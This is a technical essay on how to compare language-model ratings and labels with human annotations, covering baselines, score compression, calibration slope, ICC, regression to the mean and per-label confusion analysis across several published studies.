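Some studies report that a model is closer to the human consensus than individual people are. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, had GPT-4o rate how strongly posts on Twitter/X expressed each of 19 values, such as caring, tradition and achievement, from 0 to 6. At least four people had rated each post. The model's MAE against their average was 0.95. The researchers also compared each annotator with the average of the others and found an MAE of 1.07. They conclude that the model agrees with the consensus more than an individual annotator does. (They list stimulation, hedonism and achievement as exceptions, but in their detailed results the third exception is personal security, and the model does better on hedonism.)

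The conclusion is correct, but the comparison behind it is easy to pass. If four people rate a post 0, 0, 0 and 4 for tradition, each rater is on average 2.0 away from the mean of the other three. A program that answers 0 to every post is only 1.0 away from the mean of all four. In a later part of the study, GPT-4o gave most posts a 0 on any given value, so always guessing 0 could be a strong baseline here, and the study should have included it.

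An individual's rating contains personal noise that a prediction near the average lacks. If individual ratings of a post have variance v and n people rate it, one person's expected squared distance from the average of the other n − 1 is v + v/(n − 1). If a model's prediction differs from the population mean by d, its expected squared distance from the average of all n is d² + v/n. With four annotators, the model has the lower expected error whenever d² is below 1.08v, so it can be off by a full standard deviation of individual opinion on every post and still score better than a person.

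It is more useful to estimate how many people's ratings must be averaged to match the model's accuracy. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also report root mean squared errors of 1.45 for GPT-4o and 1.74 for individuals. If annotators' deviations are independent, these imply that v is about 2.3 and d² about 1.5. An average of k people has a squared error of v/k, so GPT-4o is about as accurate as an average of one and a half people. Assuming ten annotators per post instead of four gives the same answer.

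The choice of reference labels can also change the outcome. *Beyond correlation* (2024) found that when people are very uncertain about the items, a model's agreement with the majority label can look better than people's agreement with each other. Replacing the majority label with a single annotator's label changed both the correlations and the ranking of the models.

### When the advantage is real

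A model that lacks personal noise can still be the better tool for some jobs. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic. At least 50 members of each group had judged each of the 120 comments, and each group's average served as the correct answer. For women, a single model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's judgments.

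Amin and colleagues explain this by splitting the squared error of an average of k estimates into three parts:

MSE = μ² + γV + (1 − γ)V / k

Here μ is the bias, V is the variance of a single estimate and γ is the correlation between the errors of different estimates. Adding more estimates shrinks only the last term. A woman's own judgment is an unbiased but very noisy estimate of the group's average. The model's estimates were biased but hardly varied, so asking the same model again added little, and mixing models from different companies helped only modestly.

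Matching the accuracy of three to five people is a real advantage but still leaves large errors. For a comment that 30% of women find toxic, the average of four women's answers is typically off by 23 percentage points. If toxicity rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, guessing 50% for every comment would be as accurate as averaging two women's answers. If a model is as accurate as four women, the average of ten women's answers would have 40% of the model's squared error.

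The advantage is useful when a team needs to estimate a broad group's average view of each item and can afford only one or two labels per item. A moderator could use such estimates to decide which of 40,000 comments to review first. The estimates are less suitable for measuring a forum's overall toxicity, because a model that overestimates the toxicity of every comment by ten points also overestimates the average by ten points. One direct judgment on each of 500 comments puts the overall rate within about two percentage points, since individual deviations cancel out.

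The models' errors also grew as the target group became more specific, and were generally larger for less common groups. People asked to predict the groups' views did significantly better than most models at estimating how differently men and non-binary people would judge the same comment. An accurate estimate of a group's average doesn't show how its members differ from one another, so it can't replace a panel when their disagreement matters.

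## Checking for compressed scores and ruling out statistical artefacts

A model can beat a constant baseline and still compress its scores into part of the scale. Five checks on the human-labelled sample, taken in order, can show whether it does: overlaid histograms, the spread ratio, the calibration slope, the error at each human score level, and an agreement measure that accounts for how much the items differ. The limits of the scale or noise in the human labels can also produce some of the same patterns when a model does not compress its scores.

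### Histograms, spread ratio and calibration slope

The quickest check is to plot histograms of the human and model scores for the same items on the same axes. In the essay study by Rangel and Davalos, 97% of the models' scores were 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85% of the human scores. Both histograms should show the same kind of score, either single ratings or averages, because averages vary less. A model's averaged scores will look compressed beside individual human ratings even if the model doesn't tend to compress its scores.

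The choice of items can also affect how compressed a model's scores look. *MAGIC* (Jordan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) had language models score traits such as organisation and grammar from 0 to 6. Scores from Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, clustered near the middle, while the human scores covered the full range. But the study used only 48 essays, which a testing company had published as scored samples. Such samples probably cover the scale more evenly than ordinary exam essays do.

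The spread ratio measures the difference in spread between the histograms, and was 0.62 for the median model in the essay study. Small samples give only a rough estimate of the ratio. With 25 items and a correlation of 0.5, a measured ratio of 0.8 is compatible with true ratios from about 0.57 to 1.13. With 500 items, the range narrows to between 0.74 and 0.86.

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure that looks similar but measures something different. It uses a statistical model from educational testing to infer a hidden quality score for each item, then compares the gap between the top-rated and bottom-rated items for the language model with the same gap for people. The method deliberately sets aside differences in how raters use the visible scale, so a language model that gave every item a 3 or a 4 could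 still have a normal result.

Neither the histograms nor the spread ratio depends on which score belongs to which item. The calibration slope does. To compute the slope, fit a least-squares line that predicts the model's score from the human score. A slope of 1 means that the model's score rises by one point, on average, for each extra point from people. The slope equals the correlation multiplied by the spread ratio:

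slope = r × s_m / s_h

For the three invented comments in the first section, it is 0.54 × 0.15, or 0.08. For the median essay model, it is about 0.33 if we use the rank correlation of 0.53 in place of Pearson's.

Because the slope combines two quantities, a low value doesn't identify the fault. The table shows three invented models, with the average offset in units of the human standard deviation. (The last column is the agreement measure described below.)

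| Model | Correlation | Spread ratio | Average offset | Calibration slope | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right order, half the spread | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Weak tracking, full spread | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Right order and spread, too harsh | 1.00 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

The model with half the spread and the model with weak tracking have the same slope, but stretching the scores would completely fix the first model and not help the second.

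### Error at each human score level

The next check is to group the items by human score and average the model's scores within each group. Rangel and Davalos found that the models' scores averaged 2.15 for essays that people scored 1, and 4.00 for essays that people scored 6. The median model gave a 1 to only 8% of the essays that people scored 1, and a 5 or 6 to only 3% of those that people scored 5 or 6.

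The average signed error can be close to zero even when a model compresses its scores. Kimi-K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored the essays only 0.01 points lower than the human raters on average. It compressed its scores much as the other models did, but it scored weak essays too high and strong ones too low, so the errors cancelled out in the average.

Checking results at each score level requires enough items at the ends of the scale. Only 10 of the 1,000 essays had a human score of 6, so a few unusual essays could shift the average for that score. A team that expects few extreme items can label extra ones for this check, as long as it doesn't use the enlarged sample to estimate the model's average error in ordinary use.

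### Agreement relative to how much the items differ

The intraclass correlation (ICC) compares the disagreement between two sets of scores with how much the scores vary. It has several versions. The one that suits this purpose measures absolute agreement, so a constant offset lowers it. For one set of human scores and one set of model scores on a large number of items, it is almost identical to the concordance measure discussed with squared error:

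ICC ≈ 2·r·s_m·s_h / [s_m² + s_h² + (m̄ − h̄)²]

which is the same as

ICC ≈ 1 − MSE / [s_m² + s_h² + (m̄ − h̄)²]

The second form shows why ICC and average error can disagree. The same error lowers ICC more when the items differ little.

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example. Twelve graduate students and six language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated 25 items from each of six benchmarks. The researchers compared each item's average human score with its average model score. Normalised MAE is the MAE divided by the length of the scale. These are the results on a scale from 0 to 5.

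| Benchmark | What the raters judged | Normalised MAE | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Answers to open-ended requests | 0.085 | 0.517 |
| MoralChoice | Decisions in moral dilemmas | 0.095 | 0.891 |
| SummEval | Summaries | 0.100 | 0.582 |
| STS-B | Similarity of two sentences | 0.102 | 0.905 |
| ToxiGen | Toxicity of a text | 0.130 | 0.862 |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness of an answer | 0.157 | 0.565 |

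MT-Bench has both the lowest error and the lowest ICC. Its error of 0.085 is about 0.43 points on the five-point range. If the gaps between human and model scores are roughly normal and centred on zero, the formula implies that scores on MT-Bench had a typical standard deviation of about 0.5 points, compared with 1.5 on STS-B. If MT-Bench scores had varied as much as those on STS-B, the same error would have given an ICC of about 0.93.

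A low ICC can therefore mean that a model compresses its scores, or that the items differ little. On MT-Bench, people agreed fairly well about which answers were better, with a reliability of 0.899 for their averaged ratings, compared with 0.632 for the models'. So the answers differed in ways that people recognised, even if the differences were small, and the models rated them less consistently. The spread ratio is needed to tell whether the models also compressed their scores.

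With 25 items per benchmark, an ICC of 0.517 has a 95% interval of very roughly 0.17 to 0.75. This interval is narrow enough to separate MT-Bench from STS-B, but not from SummEval or TruthfulQA. On a scale from 0 to 10, MT-Bench again had the lowest error, but its ICC of 0.570 was higher than those of SummEval and TruthfulQA.

Combining different kinds of items can also raise ICC without any improvement in the model. Li and colleagues report an ICC of 0.853 for all 150 items together, although the average of the six separate figures is 0.72. Combined items can vary more than those within one benchmark, because one benchmark's typical score may be higher than another's. Combining items doesn't improve MAE in this way, and the combined figure of 0.111 is the average of the six. Choosing items for their variety has a similar effect to combining them. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals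 a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) drew 300 samples evenly from those that its model judges had scored low, medium and high. It warns that the wider range inflates the agreement between people and judges on those samples.

Moderate compression also lowers ICC only slightly. A model with perfect order and half the human spread still gets 0.80. Dividing the ICC by the correlation isolates the part lost to offset and spread. For a model with no offset and a spread ratio of 0.62, like the median essay model's, the result is 0.90, so compression lowers its ICC by only a tenth, far less than weak tracking does.

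### Scoring clock drawings

In a widely used test for cognitive impairment, a person draws a clock showing ten past eleven, and a trained rater scores the drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models score these drawings. They took 597 drawings from a national study of older Americans, about 100 at each score level, and compared several general models with an image model (a vision transformer) that they had trained on other drawings from the same study.

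OpenAI's GPT-5 and the vision model did about equally well on one common measure, coming within one point of the human score on 92% and 91% of drawings respectively. But GPT-5's MAE was higher, at 0.67 against 0.52, and it did poorly at the ends of the scale. It gave a 5 to only 22 of the 100 drawings that people had rated 5, and a 4 to another 60. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 5 to only three of those 100. GPT-5 also gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that people had rated 0.

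Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 makes errors towards the centre at a significantly higher rate than the vision model, 34.0% against 25.6%. These figures appear to be shares of all the drawings, which fits the reported test statistic. GPT-5 also made more errors overall. Its MAE, squared error and within-one-point accuracy imply that it missed the exact score on about 57% of drawings, against about 42% for the vision model. On those estimates, roughly 60% of each model's errors were towards the centre.

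The difference in calibration slope is also small. GPT-5's slope was 0.049 lower than the vision model's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.002 to 0.096. Over the 0-to-5 scale, that amounts to about a quarter of a point.

GPT-5's scores for the best drawings don't fit a simple account of compression either. The lower row of this table is partly inferred from the model's reported accuracy at separating scores of 4 and 5 from lower ones.

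| Human score | GPT-5 gave a 5 | GPT-5 gave a 4 | GPT-5 gave a 3 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22 | 60 | 18 |
| 4 | 26 | about 54 | about 20 |

Compression alone keeps items in order, so GPT-5 should still score drawings that humans rated 5 higher than those they rated 4. Here the two groups have almost the same scores. Because GPT-5 sometimes gives a 5, Zhang and colleagues argue that it can distinguish the two levels but avoids extreme scores. The counts suggest instead that it couldn't distinguish them, or that the human labels at the top of the scale are noisy. The vision model's lower overall error is some evidence that the labels contain information GPT-5 missed, although that model was also trained on the labels and so learned how the raters separate one score from the next.

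When Zhang and colleagues added 30 scored drawings to the prompt, five per level, GPT-5 gave 52% of the top drawings a 5, up from 22%, and its MAE fell to 0.56. It improved less at the bottom, where the share of correct scores rose from 35% to 41%. They call the tendency intrinsic because the examples didn't remove it, but it shrank so much that it seems to depend heavily on what the prompt contains.

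They also tested whether medical language lowered GPT-5's scores, by presenting the task as rating image quality instead. The share of top drawings that got a 5 fell to 5%, so medical language wasn't holding the scores down. But the new prompt also specified that the clock should show 11:10, which the printed medical prompt didn't, and this may have made GPT-5 score the hands more strictly.

How much these errors matter depends on how the scores are used. Zhang and colleagues warn that errors at the ends of the scale affect screening most, but their own screening analysis counts any score of 3 or less as a sign of impairment. Changing a 0 to a 1 or a 5 to a 4 therefore doesn't change the screening result, and those two changes account for 117 of GPT-5's errors. They would matter more to a doctor tracking one patient's decline.

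### Why errors at the ends point inward

A model can't score a drawing above 5 or below 0, so all 141 of GPT-5's errors on drawings that people rated 0 or 5 had to be towards the centre of the scale, whatever caused them. These drawings make up about 70% of the roughly 203 whose scores GPT-5 moved towards the centre.

Random error is enough to produce the pattern. Suppose a rater gives the right score 60% of the time, aims one point too high 20% of the time and aims one point too low 20% of the time, with any score below 0 recorded as 0 and any score above 5 recorded as 5. The rater's average is exactly right for drawings that deserve a 1, 2, 3 or 4, but it is 0.2 for those that deserve a 0 and 4.8 for those that deserve a 5. With equal numbers of drawings at each level, the calibration slope is 0.943, even though the rater has no aversion to extreme scores. That is 0.057 below 1, a larger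 gap than the one between GPT-5 and the vision model.

The levels next to the ends are more informative, because scores there can be either too high or too low. GPT-5 gave a 0 to only two of the drawings rated 1, so any other errors at that level were too high. Among the drawings rated 4, it gave 26 too high a score and about 20 too low a score. This is consistent with compression at the bottom of the scale, but not at the top.

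The model can also be compared with a second human rater. If that rater's scores also shift 0.2 points toward the middle at the ends of the scale, only a larger shift in the model's scores needs a separate explanation.

### How noisy human scores create apparent compression

Sorting items by a noisy human score produces a similar pattern, known as regression to the mean. Essays with very high scores include some that deserved them and some that happened to get a generous rater. If someone else scored the same essays, their average would be lower. Essays with very low scores include some that happened to get a harsh rater, so their average would be higher on a second scoring.

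Suppose single human ratings have an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and two people's ratings correlate at 0.6. In a simple linear model, essays that one person rated 5 deserve an average of

3 + 0.6 × (5 − 3) = 4.2

A perfect model would give essays with a human score of 5 an average of 4.2, so it would appear to underrate them by 0.8 and to overrate essays with a 1 by the same amount. Its calibration slope would be 0.6 and its spread ratio √0.6, or 0.77. Averaging the scores of several raters reduces the problem. With five raters per essay, the slope would be 0.88 and the spread ratio 0.94.

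We can roughly estimate how much of the compression in Rangel and Davalos's essay study might come from noise. They cite a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.745 between human raters. If that figure is close to the correlation between two raters, and each published score is as noisy as one rater's, a perfect model would give essays scored 6 an average of about 5.2 and essays scored 1 an average of about 1.5. The model's actual averages were 4.00 and 2.15. Noise could then explain around 40% of the apparent compression at each end of the scale, and less if the published scores are more reliable than a single rater's.

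EmoBank's arousal ratings are much noisier. Given the reader agreement estimated earlier, a model that predicted the underlying average perfectly would have a spread ratio of about 0.74. Qwen3-8B's ratings varied about half as much as the human ones, so noise in the human averages probably explains only part of the shortfall.

Sorting items by the model's score avoids this artefact, because noise in the human ratings then averages out within each group. The slope of human scores against model scores is the recalibration factor used earlier, the correlation divided by the spread ratio. For the median essay model it is about 0.85. Because this is below 1, the model's scores vary slightly too much by this test, given how weakly they correlate with the human scores, even though they vary less than the human scores do.

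### Checking essay scores with a second rater

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) used two sets of human ratings to separate compression from regression to the mean. The study covered 977 practice essays for a Brazilian university entrance exam, scored from 0 to 1,000, and 1,400 English essays from four school writing tasks. Twelve language models scored the Brazilian essays, but only 11 scored the English ones, after the provider withdrew a model. Sunkavalli registered the study's main hypotheses before collecting data, but the analysis of compression was exploratory.

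On the Brazilian essays, compression looked severe. The models scored the weakest fifth 62 points higher than people did and the strongest fifth 216 points lower. But those essays had only one set of human scores, so Sunkavalli treats these gaps as upper bounds.

Two trained raters had scored every English essay independently. Sunkavalli sorted the essays by the first rater's score and measured how far each model's score was from the second rater's. Essays that the first rater overrated can still land in the top group, but the second rater is no more likely than usual to overrate them. In the example above, the essays that one person rated 5 would average 4.2 from both the second rater and a perfect model, so the gap would be zero. A model with compressed scores would still score strong essays lower than the second rater did, and weak ones higher.

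Compression still appeared in this check in two of the four sets. In one, the median model's score fell by 0.72 points relative to the second rater's as essay quality rose, on a scale with a 5-point range. In the other, it fell by 3.28 points on a 12-point range. All 11 models showed the pattern in both sets. The third set showed no compression, and the fourth, which contained long narrative essays, showed the reverse. There, the median model's score rose by 2.04 points relative to the second rater's on a 25-point range, so models were relatively generous to the best writers.

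As a control, Sunkavalli compared the two human raters in the same way and found slopes in the opposite direction wherever the models showed compression. This result provides less support than it seems to, because sorting essays by the first rater's noisy scores should by itself produce such a slope, making that rater look generous on strong essays and harsh on weak ones. The evidence for compression comes mainly from comparing the models with the second rater.

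The check assumes that the two raters' errors are unrelated, so it can't remove a preference that both share. If both trained raters reward long essays more than the scoring guide justifies, a model that ignores length will appear to compress its scores however the researcher sorts the essays.

### What correlation leaves out

The same audit shows why a team shouldn't replace average error with correlation alone. On the Brazilian essays, all 12 models had correlations with the human scores between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average scores differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, with a correlation of 0.50, scored the essays 30 points above the human average, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a correlation of 0.53, scored them 189 points below it.

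Unlike correlation, average error reflects these offsets. When three answers per essay were averaged, the root mean squared error was 183 points for Llama 3.3 70B and 243 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On the English essays, the two trained people's average scores differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the models' averages spanned 15% to 33% of it.

An offset measured on one version of a model may not apply to the next. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Brazilian essays 133 points lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5 had. A team that changed versions halfway through a project could mistake the lower scores for a decline in students' writing.

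The average signed error is therefore worth reporting with the spread ratio and the correlation. Together, they cover the three parts of squared error described earlier, and each reveals a fault that the other two can miss.

### Scores that bunch near the top, or spread too widely

Models sometimes favour the top of a scale rather than the middle. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models to rate chatbot answers one at a time, without a reference answer. The answers came from pairs in which one was preferred over the other. On a scale from 1 to 10, the preferred answers often averaged above 8, and some models gave even the rejected ones averages between 7 and 8.

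This bunching produced many ties. On a scale from 1 to 5, Llama 3.3 70B gave the preferred answer a higher score in 50.1% of pairs and an equal score in another 42.5%. On the 10-point scale, ties fell to about 27%. A team ranking answers would lose a lot of information to these ties, even if the scores were close to human scores on average.

High scores may be accurate, because people's scores will also bunch near the top if most of the answers are good. Girrbach and colleagues took the preferences in this experiment from GPT-4, so the comparison doesn't show whether people would have spread their scores more widely. Overlaid histograms of the model's and people's scores would show this if people had rated the same answers.

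Other models exaggerate differences. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) compared raw code recovered from compiled programs with versions that a language model had rewritten to be easier to read. A model judge and a human rater both preferred the rewritten code in at least 18 of 20 pairs. But the gap between the judge's scores for the two versions was 2.8 times as large as the human's, mostly because the judge and the human disagreed about the raw code. This evidence comes from one person and 20 pairs, but GPT-5's strong reaction to unconventional spelling, described earlier, also suggests that some models exaggerate. Stretching every model's scores by default would therefore be a mistake.

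### Possible causes of compression

Rangel and Davalos found compressed scores in 18 open models from nine families and argue that a single training procedure is unlikely to be the cause. They suggest that scoring guides give models too little help at the extremes, where examples are also rare. GPT-5's improvement on clock drawings after seeing examples fits this explanation. But the explanation is incomplete, because both the essay guide and the clock-drawing prompt described every score level.

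Models may also reward different qualities than people do. In the same essay study, human scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with essay length, compared with 0.42 for the median model. That model overrated the shortest fifth of the essays by 0.52 points and underrated the longest fifth by 0.78. Since people tend to give long essays high scores, a model that gives less weight to length will seem to compress the scale. Rangel and Davalos note that such a model might follow the scoring guide more closely than people do. To test this explanation, a team could compare the model's errors on long and short essays that received the same human score.

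Girrbach and colleagues attribute the high scores in their study partly to the lack of a reference answer, since most answers look good in isolation, and partly to the use of a few whole numbers as ratings. When the task was to pick the better of two answers, averaging the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, worked as well as or better than ordinary 10-point ratings for most general-purpose models. This suggests that some models make finer distinctions than their written scores show, but it doesn't explain why those scores are high.

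Prompts can also affect how much simulated people differ. In *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer fraction problems as typical students would. The simulated students were too accurate and too alike. Giving each one a different set of mastered skills brought the distribution of ability closer to that of 536 real students for all eight model setups. These results concern variation among simulated test-takers, so they are only indirect evidence about why a model's scores for different essays are too similar.

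Zhang and colleagues propose that compression comes from preference training, in which developers adjust a model towards outputs that people rate highly. People often avoid the ends of rating scales, and the researchers suggest that models learn to do the same. Compression across many model families is consistent with this, since most chat models go through some form of preference training. But the hypothesis doesn't easily explain why scores bunch near the top in one task, or why compression disappears or reverses on some sets of essays. None of these studies tested it directly. A direct test would require scoring the same items with a model before and after preference training, then checking whether the spread ratio fell by more than any change in correlation would explain.

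## Comparing model and human labels category by category

A model that sorts comments into categories can overuse a safe label such as "neutral" or "other", much as a model that rates items on a scale can use too narrow a range of scores. A per-category profile shows which labels a model overuses and whether it puts them on the right items.

### A profile for each label

For each label, let hᵢ be the share of annotators who gave that label to item i, and mᵢ the share of the model's answers for item i that chose it. The human rate is the average of hᵢ over all items, and the model rate is the average of mᵢ. The profile lists both rates, their difference (model minus human), their ratio (model divided by human) and the correlation between hᵢ and mᵢ across items.

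The difference between the model's and humans' rates of using a label matters most to someone estimating how common that label is in a corpus. The ratio of the model's rate to the human rate is more sensitive to errors on rare labels. If people use a label on 2% of items and the model never uses it, the difference is only two percentage points, but the ratio is 0.

Each figure needs an interval. The simplest method is a bootstrap, which resamples the items with replacement a few thousand times, keeping each item's human and model labels together, and recomputes the profile each time. Suppose people and a model each use a label 20 times, and half of those uses fall on the same items. The ratio of their counts is 1, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.65 to 1.55. With 100 uses each, it runs from about 0.82 to 1.22. For labels with fewer than 20 human uses, a team could reasonably report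 only the raw counts.

### Two models with the same average distance

Suppose people read 1,000 comments and all agree that 400 are hostile, 400 are supportive and 200 are neutral. Two models label each comment ten times. Model C gives a comment the same label every time and is right on 680 comments. Model D is always right on neutral comments. On each hostile or supportive comment, it gives the right label six times and "neutral" four times.

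Models C and D have the same average total variation distance, 0.32, but very different profiles. Model C has a distance of 1 on 320 comments and 0 on the rest, while Model D has a distance of 0.4 on 800 comments.

| Label | Human rate | C: rate | C: ratio | C: correlation | D: rate | D: ratio | D: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 40% | 40% | 1.0 | 0.50 | 24% | 0.6 | 1.00 |
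| Supportive | 40% | 40% | 1.0 | 0.50 | 24% | 0.6 | 1.00 |
| Neutral | 20% | 20% | 1.0 | 0.50 | 52% | 2.6 | 1.00 |

Model D's fault is visible only in the rates, and Model C's only in the correlations. A confusion matrix has a row for each human label. Here, each row shows how the model labeled the items that humans gave that label, as a percentage for each model label.

| Human label | C: hostile | C: supportive | C: neutral | D: hostile | D: supportive | D: neutral |
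|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 70 | 20 | 10 | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Supportive | 20 | 70 | 10 | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Neutral | 20 | 20 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Model D's fault is easy to fix, since its most frequent answer is right for every comment. Adjusting Model C's rates can't help, because they are already right. (JSD, which often rewards hedging, would favour Model D, at 0.19 against 0.32.)

Something very close to Model C has occurred in practice. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, tested three open 7-billion-parameter models, all now dated, on labelling tweets. Zephyr called 43.0% of 500 tweets hate speech, exactly the human figure. But it missed about 68 of the 215 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged about 68 of the other 285, so the errors cancelled. Its correlation with the human labels works out at 0.45. Mistral called 75.2% of the same tweets hateful, yet its correlation was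 0.40. Zephyr looks far better than Mistral on the overall share alone, but it was only slightly better at picking out the hateful tweets.

### Finding out where the missing labels went

Many studies report precision and recall for each label. Precision is the share of the model's uses of a label that match the human label, and recall is the share of the human uses that the model finds. Recall divided by precision equals the ratio of model uses to human uses, so a large gap between the two is another sign that the model overuses or underuses the label. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of harmful election posts, suggests that recall can be the more representative measure when the purpose is detection. However, recall alone can mislead, because a model that called every post satire would have perfect recall for satire.

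In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li (2026) use these figures to decide which labels to investigate. They pick out labels with unusually low scores or a large gap between precision and recall, then find the main confusions in the matrix. For each confusion, a researcher reads five to ten affected texts to determine whether the fault lies with the model, the codebook or the human labels.

Tai and Li tried this with Llama 3.3 70B on news reports of political violence in Pakistan, using a published codebook with 12 event types. Of the reports that humans labeled "other", the model gave only 42% the same label and labeled another 30% as assassinations. The codebook made this mismatch likely because it counted a body found with bullet wounds as an assassination without requiring any sign that the killer had chosen that victim. Tai and Li rewrote the entries for both labels. On new reports, the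 model's F1 score for "other", which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.43 to 0.54.

The model also found only 46% of government attacks on civilians, but Tai and Li did not revise the codebook for this category. Human coders had given different labels to near-identical reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses, so rewording the codebook would have meant trying to match inconsistent labels.

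Tai and Li's other case shows how the choice of sample can create apparent over-use of a label. The texts were statements about European summits, labelled as claiming credit, sharing credit, shifting blame or "descriptive". Llama used "descriptive" 70 times and people used it 50 times, a ratio of 1.4. But Tai and Li had drawn similar numbers of statements from the three larger classes, and in the full corpus 60.5% of statements are descriptive. If the model made errors at the same rates there, and the other three classes kept the same proportions to one another, it would label about 59% of the corpus descriptive, a ratio of about 0.98. The model did still confuse the classes, calling almost a quarter of the credit and blame statements descriptive. The row percentages of a confusion matrix carry over from a balanced sample to the full corpus, but label rates, ratios and precision need reweighting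 first.

It also helps to read the confusion matrix itself, because a paper's description may not match it. In *Proxy-Validated LLM UX Micro-Simulations*, Maiorano (2026) had GPT-4.1 sort 500 app reviews by type of problem and reported that its largest error was mistaking features for interface design. But the paper's table lists only 12 such reviews, compared with 30 in which the model mistook performance problems for missing or faulty features.

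### Bengali comments and the "other" label

Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026) collected more than 58,000 Bengali comments from six social media platforms for *MultiSoc-4D*. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok each labelled a quarter of the comments for topic, sentiment, hatefulness and sarcasm, and all four also labelled a shared fifth of the data. The paper identifies the models only by product name. People labelled 500 comments for comparison. For some of the labels, the table shows how many times people used the label, followed by each model's ratio.

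| Label | Human uses | ChatGPT | Gemini | Grok | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic: other | 291 | 1.47 | 1.34 | 1.52 | 0.58 |
| Topic: national | 96 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 1.99 |
| Topic: technology | 20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.25 |
| Sentiment: neutral | 316 | 1.41 | 1.46 | 1.49 | 0.55 |
| Sentiment: negative | 90 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 2.57 |
| Hateful | 46 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
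| Sarcastic | 35 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.94 |

Three of the models overused "other" and "neutral" and almost never used "technology". Small counts don't explain this. ChatGPT labeled two comments "technology", compared with 20 in the human labels. That is a ratio of 0.10, and the upper end of its interval is only about 0.4.

Pramanik and colleagues call the pattern "instruction-induced label collapse" and argue that it comes from the instructions, not from any particular model. The instructions certainly encouraged it by telling annotators to choose "other", "neutral" and "no" when in doubt, and the models' prompt added "Prioritize neutral labeling where appropriate". But Claude had the same instructions and erred in the opposite direction on topic and sentiment. The study also has no run without the default rule, which would be needed to measure the instructions' effect.

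Averaging the four models hides this disagreement. Their average ratio for "negative" is 0.84, which looks like mild under-use, but three models used the label at most a third as often as people, and Claude used it more than twice as often as people.

Many of Claude's ratios are close to 1, but this doesn't support the paper's conclusion that Claude is the most effective annotator, because the ratios compare only how many comments received each label. If Claude had assigned its 33 "sarcastic" labels at random, about two would have landed on the 35 comments that people found sarcastic, and its ratio would still be 0.94. There is some reason to worry about such mismatches, because on the shared comments the four models agreed about sarcasm no more than chance would predict. At least some of the models must have marked the wrong comments. A confusion matrix against the human labels would show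 how often each model's labels matched them, but the paper doesn't include one.

Its headline claim that the models missed 79% of hateful comments and 75% of sarcastic ones has the same weakness. Those figures seem to come from differences between the human and model counts, and they don't match the table above. The models marked 14 comments as hateful on average, so they found at most 14 of the 46 hateful comments and missed at least 70%. For sarcasm, the minimum is 61%. The true figures are higher than these minimums if the models applied either label to comments that humans didn't.

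### What "neutral" means in a study of political stance

Kotte's study also covered 280 tweets about abortion. People had labelled 67.5% of them "against", 16.4% "favor" and 16.1% "none". With a plain prompt, Zephyr labelled only 27.9% "against", and Mistral and Qwen2.5 each labelled 43.9%. Kotte reports that the models' labels shifted towards "none" and calls this neutrality bias, a softening of strong political positions that might come from training models to give socially acceptable answers. The paper gives model shares only for "against", so readers can't tell how many tweets moved to "none" rather than "favor".

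Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko, who created the dataset, originally gave annotators separate options for a neutral writer and for a tweet with no clue to the writer's stance (*Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, 2016). They merged the two into "none" because annotators chose "neutral" for fewer than 1% of tweets. A "none" label from a model therefore means that it inferred no position from the tweet, although the name "neutrality bias" suggests that it classified the writer as a moderate.

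The human annotators had good reason to infer a stance. Their instructions listed ways a tweet could reveal one indirectly, such as by supporting an ally of the target or attacking an opponent. Mohammad and colleagues had also removed the hashtags they used to find the tweets, many of which revealed the author's position, and set aside the 28% of tweets on which fewer than 60% of annotators agreed. Kotte's models got a one-line instruction to label the author's stance as against, favor or none. The models may have avoided a sensitive judgment or applied a stricter standard of evidence than the annotators did.

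The results from Kotte's other prompts don't show which explanation is right. Wording that stressed safety and fairness lowered the "against" share from 43.9% to 37.1% for Mistral and from 27.9% to 25.0% for Zephyr, as one would expect if the models were avoiding offence. But it raised Qwen's share from 43.9% to 46.1%. Asking for brief reasoning first raised Mistral's share to 53.9%, the closest any model came to the human share. A better test would give the models the original instructions with all four options, and score tweets that openly state a position separately from tweets that only imply one. If the models still chose "none" for tweets that openly state a position, caution would be the more likely cause.

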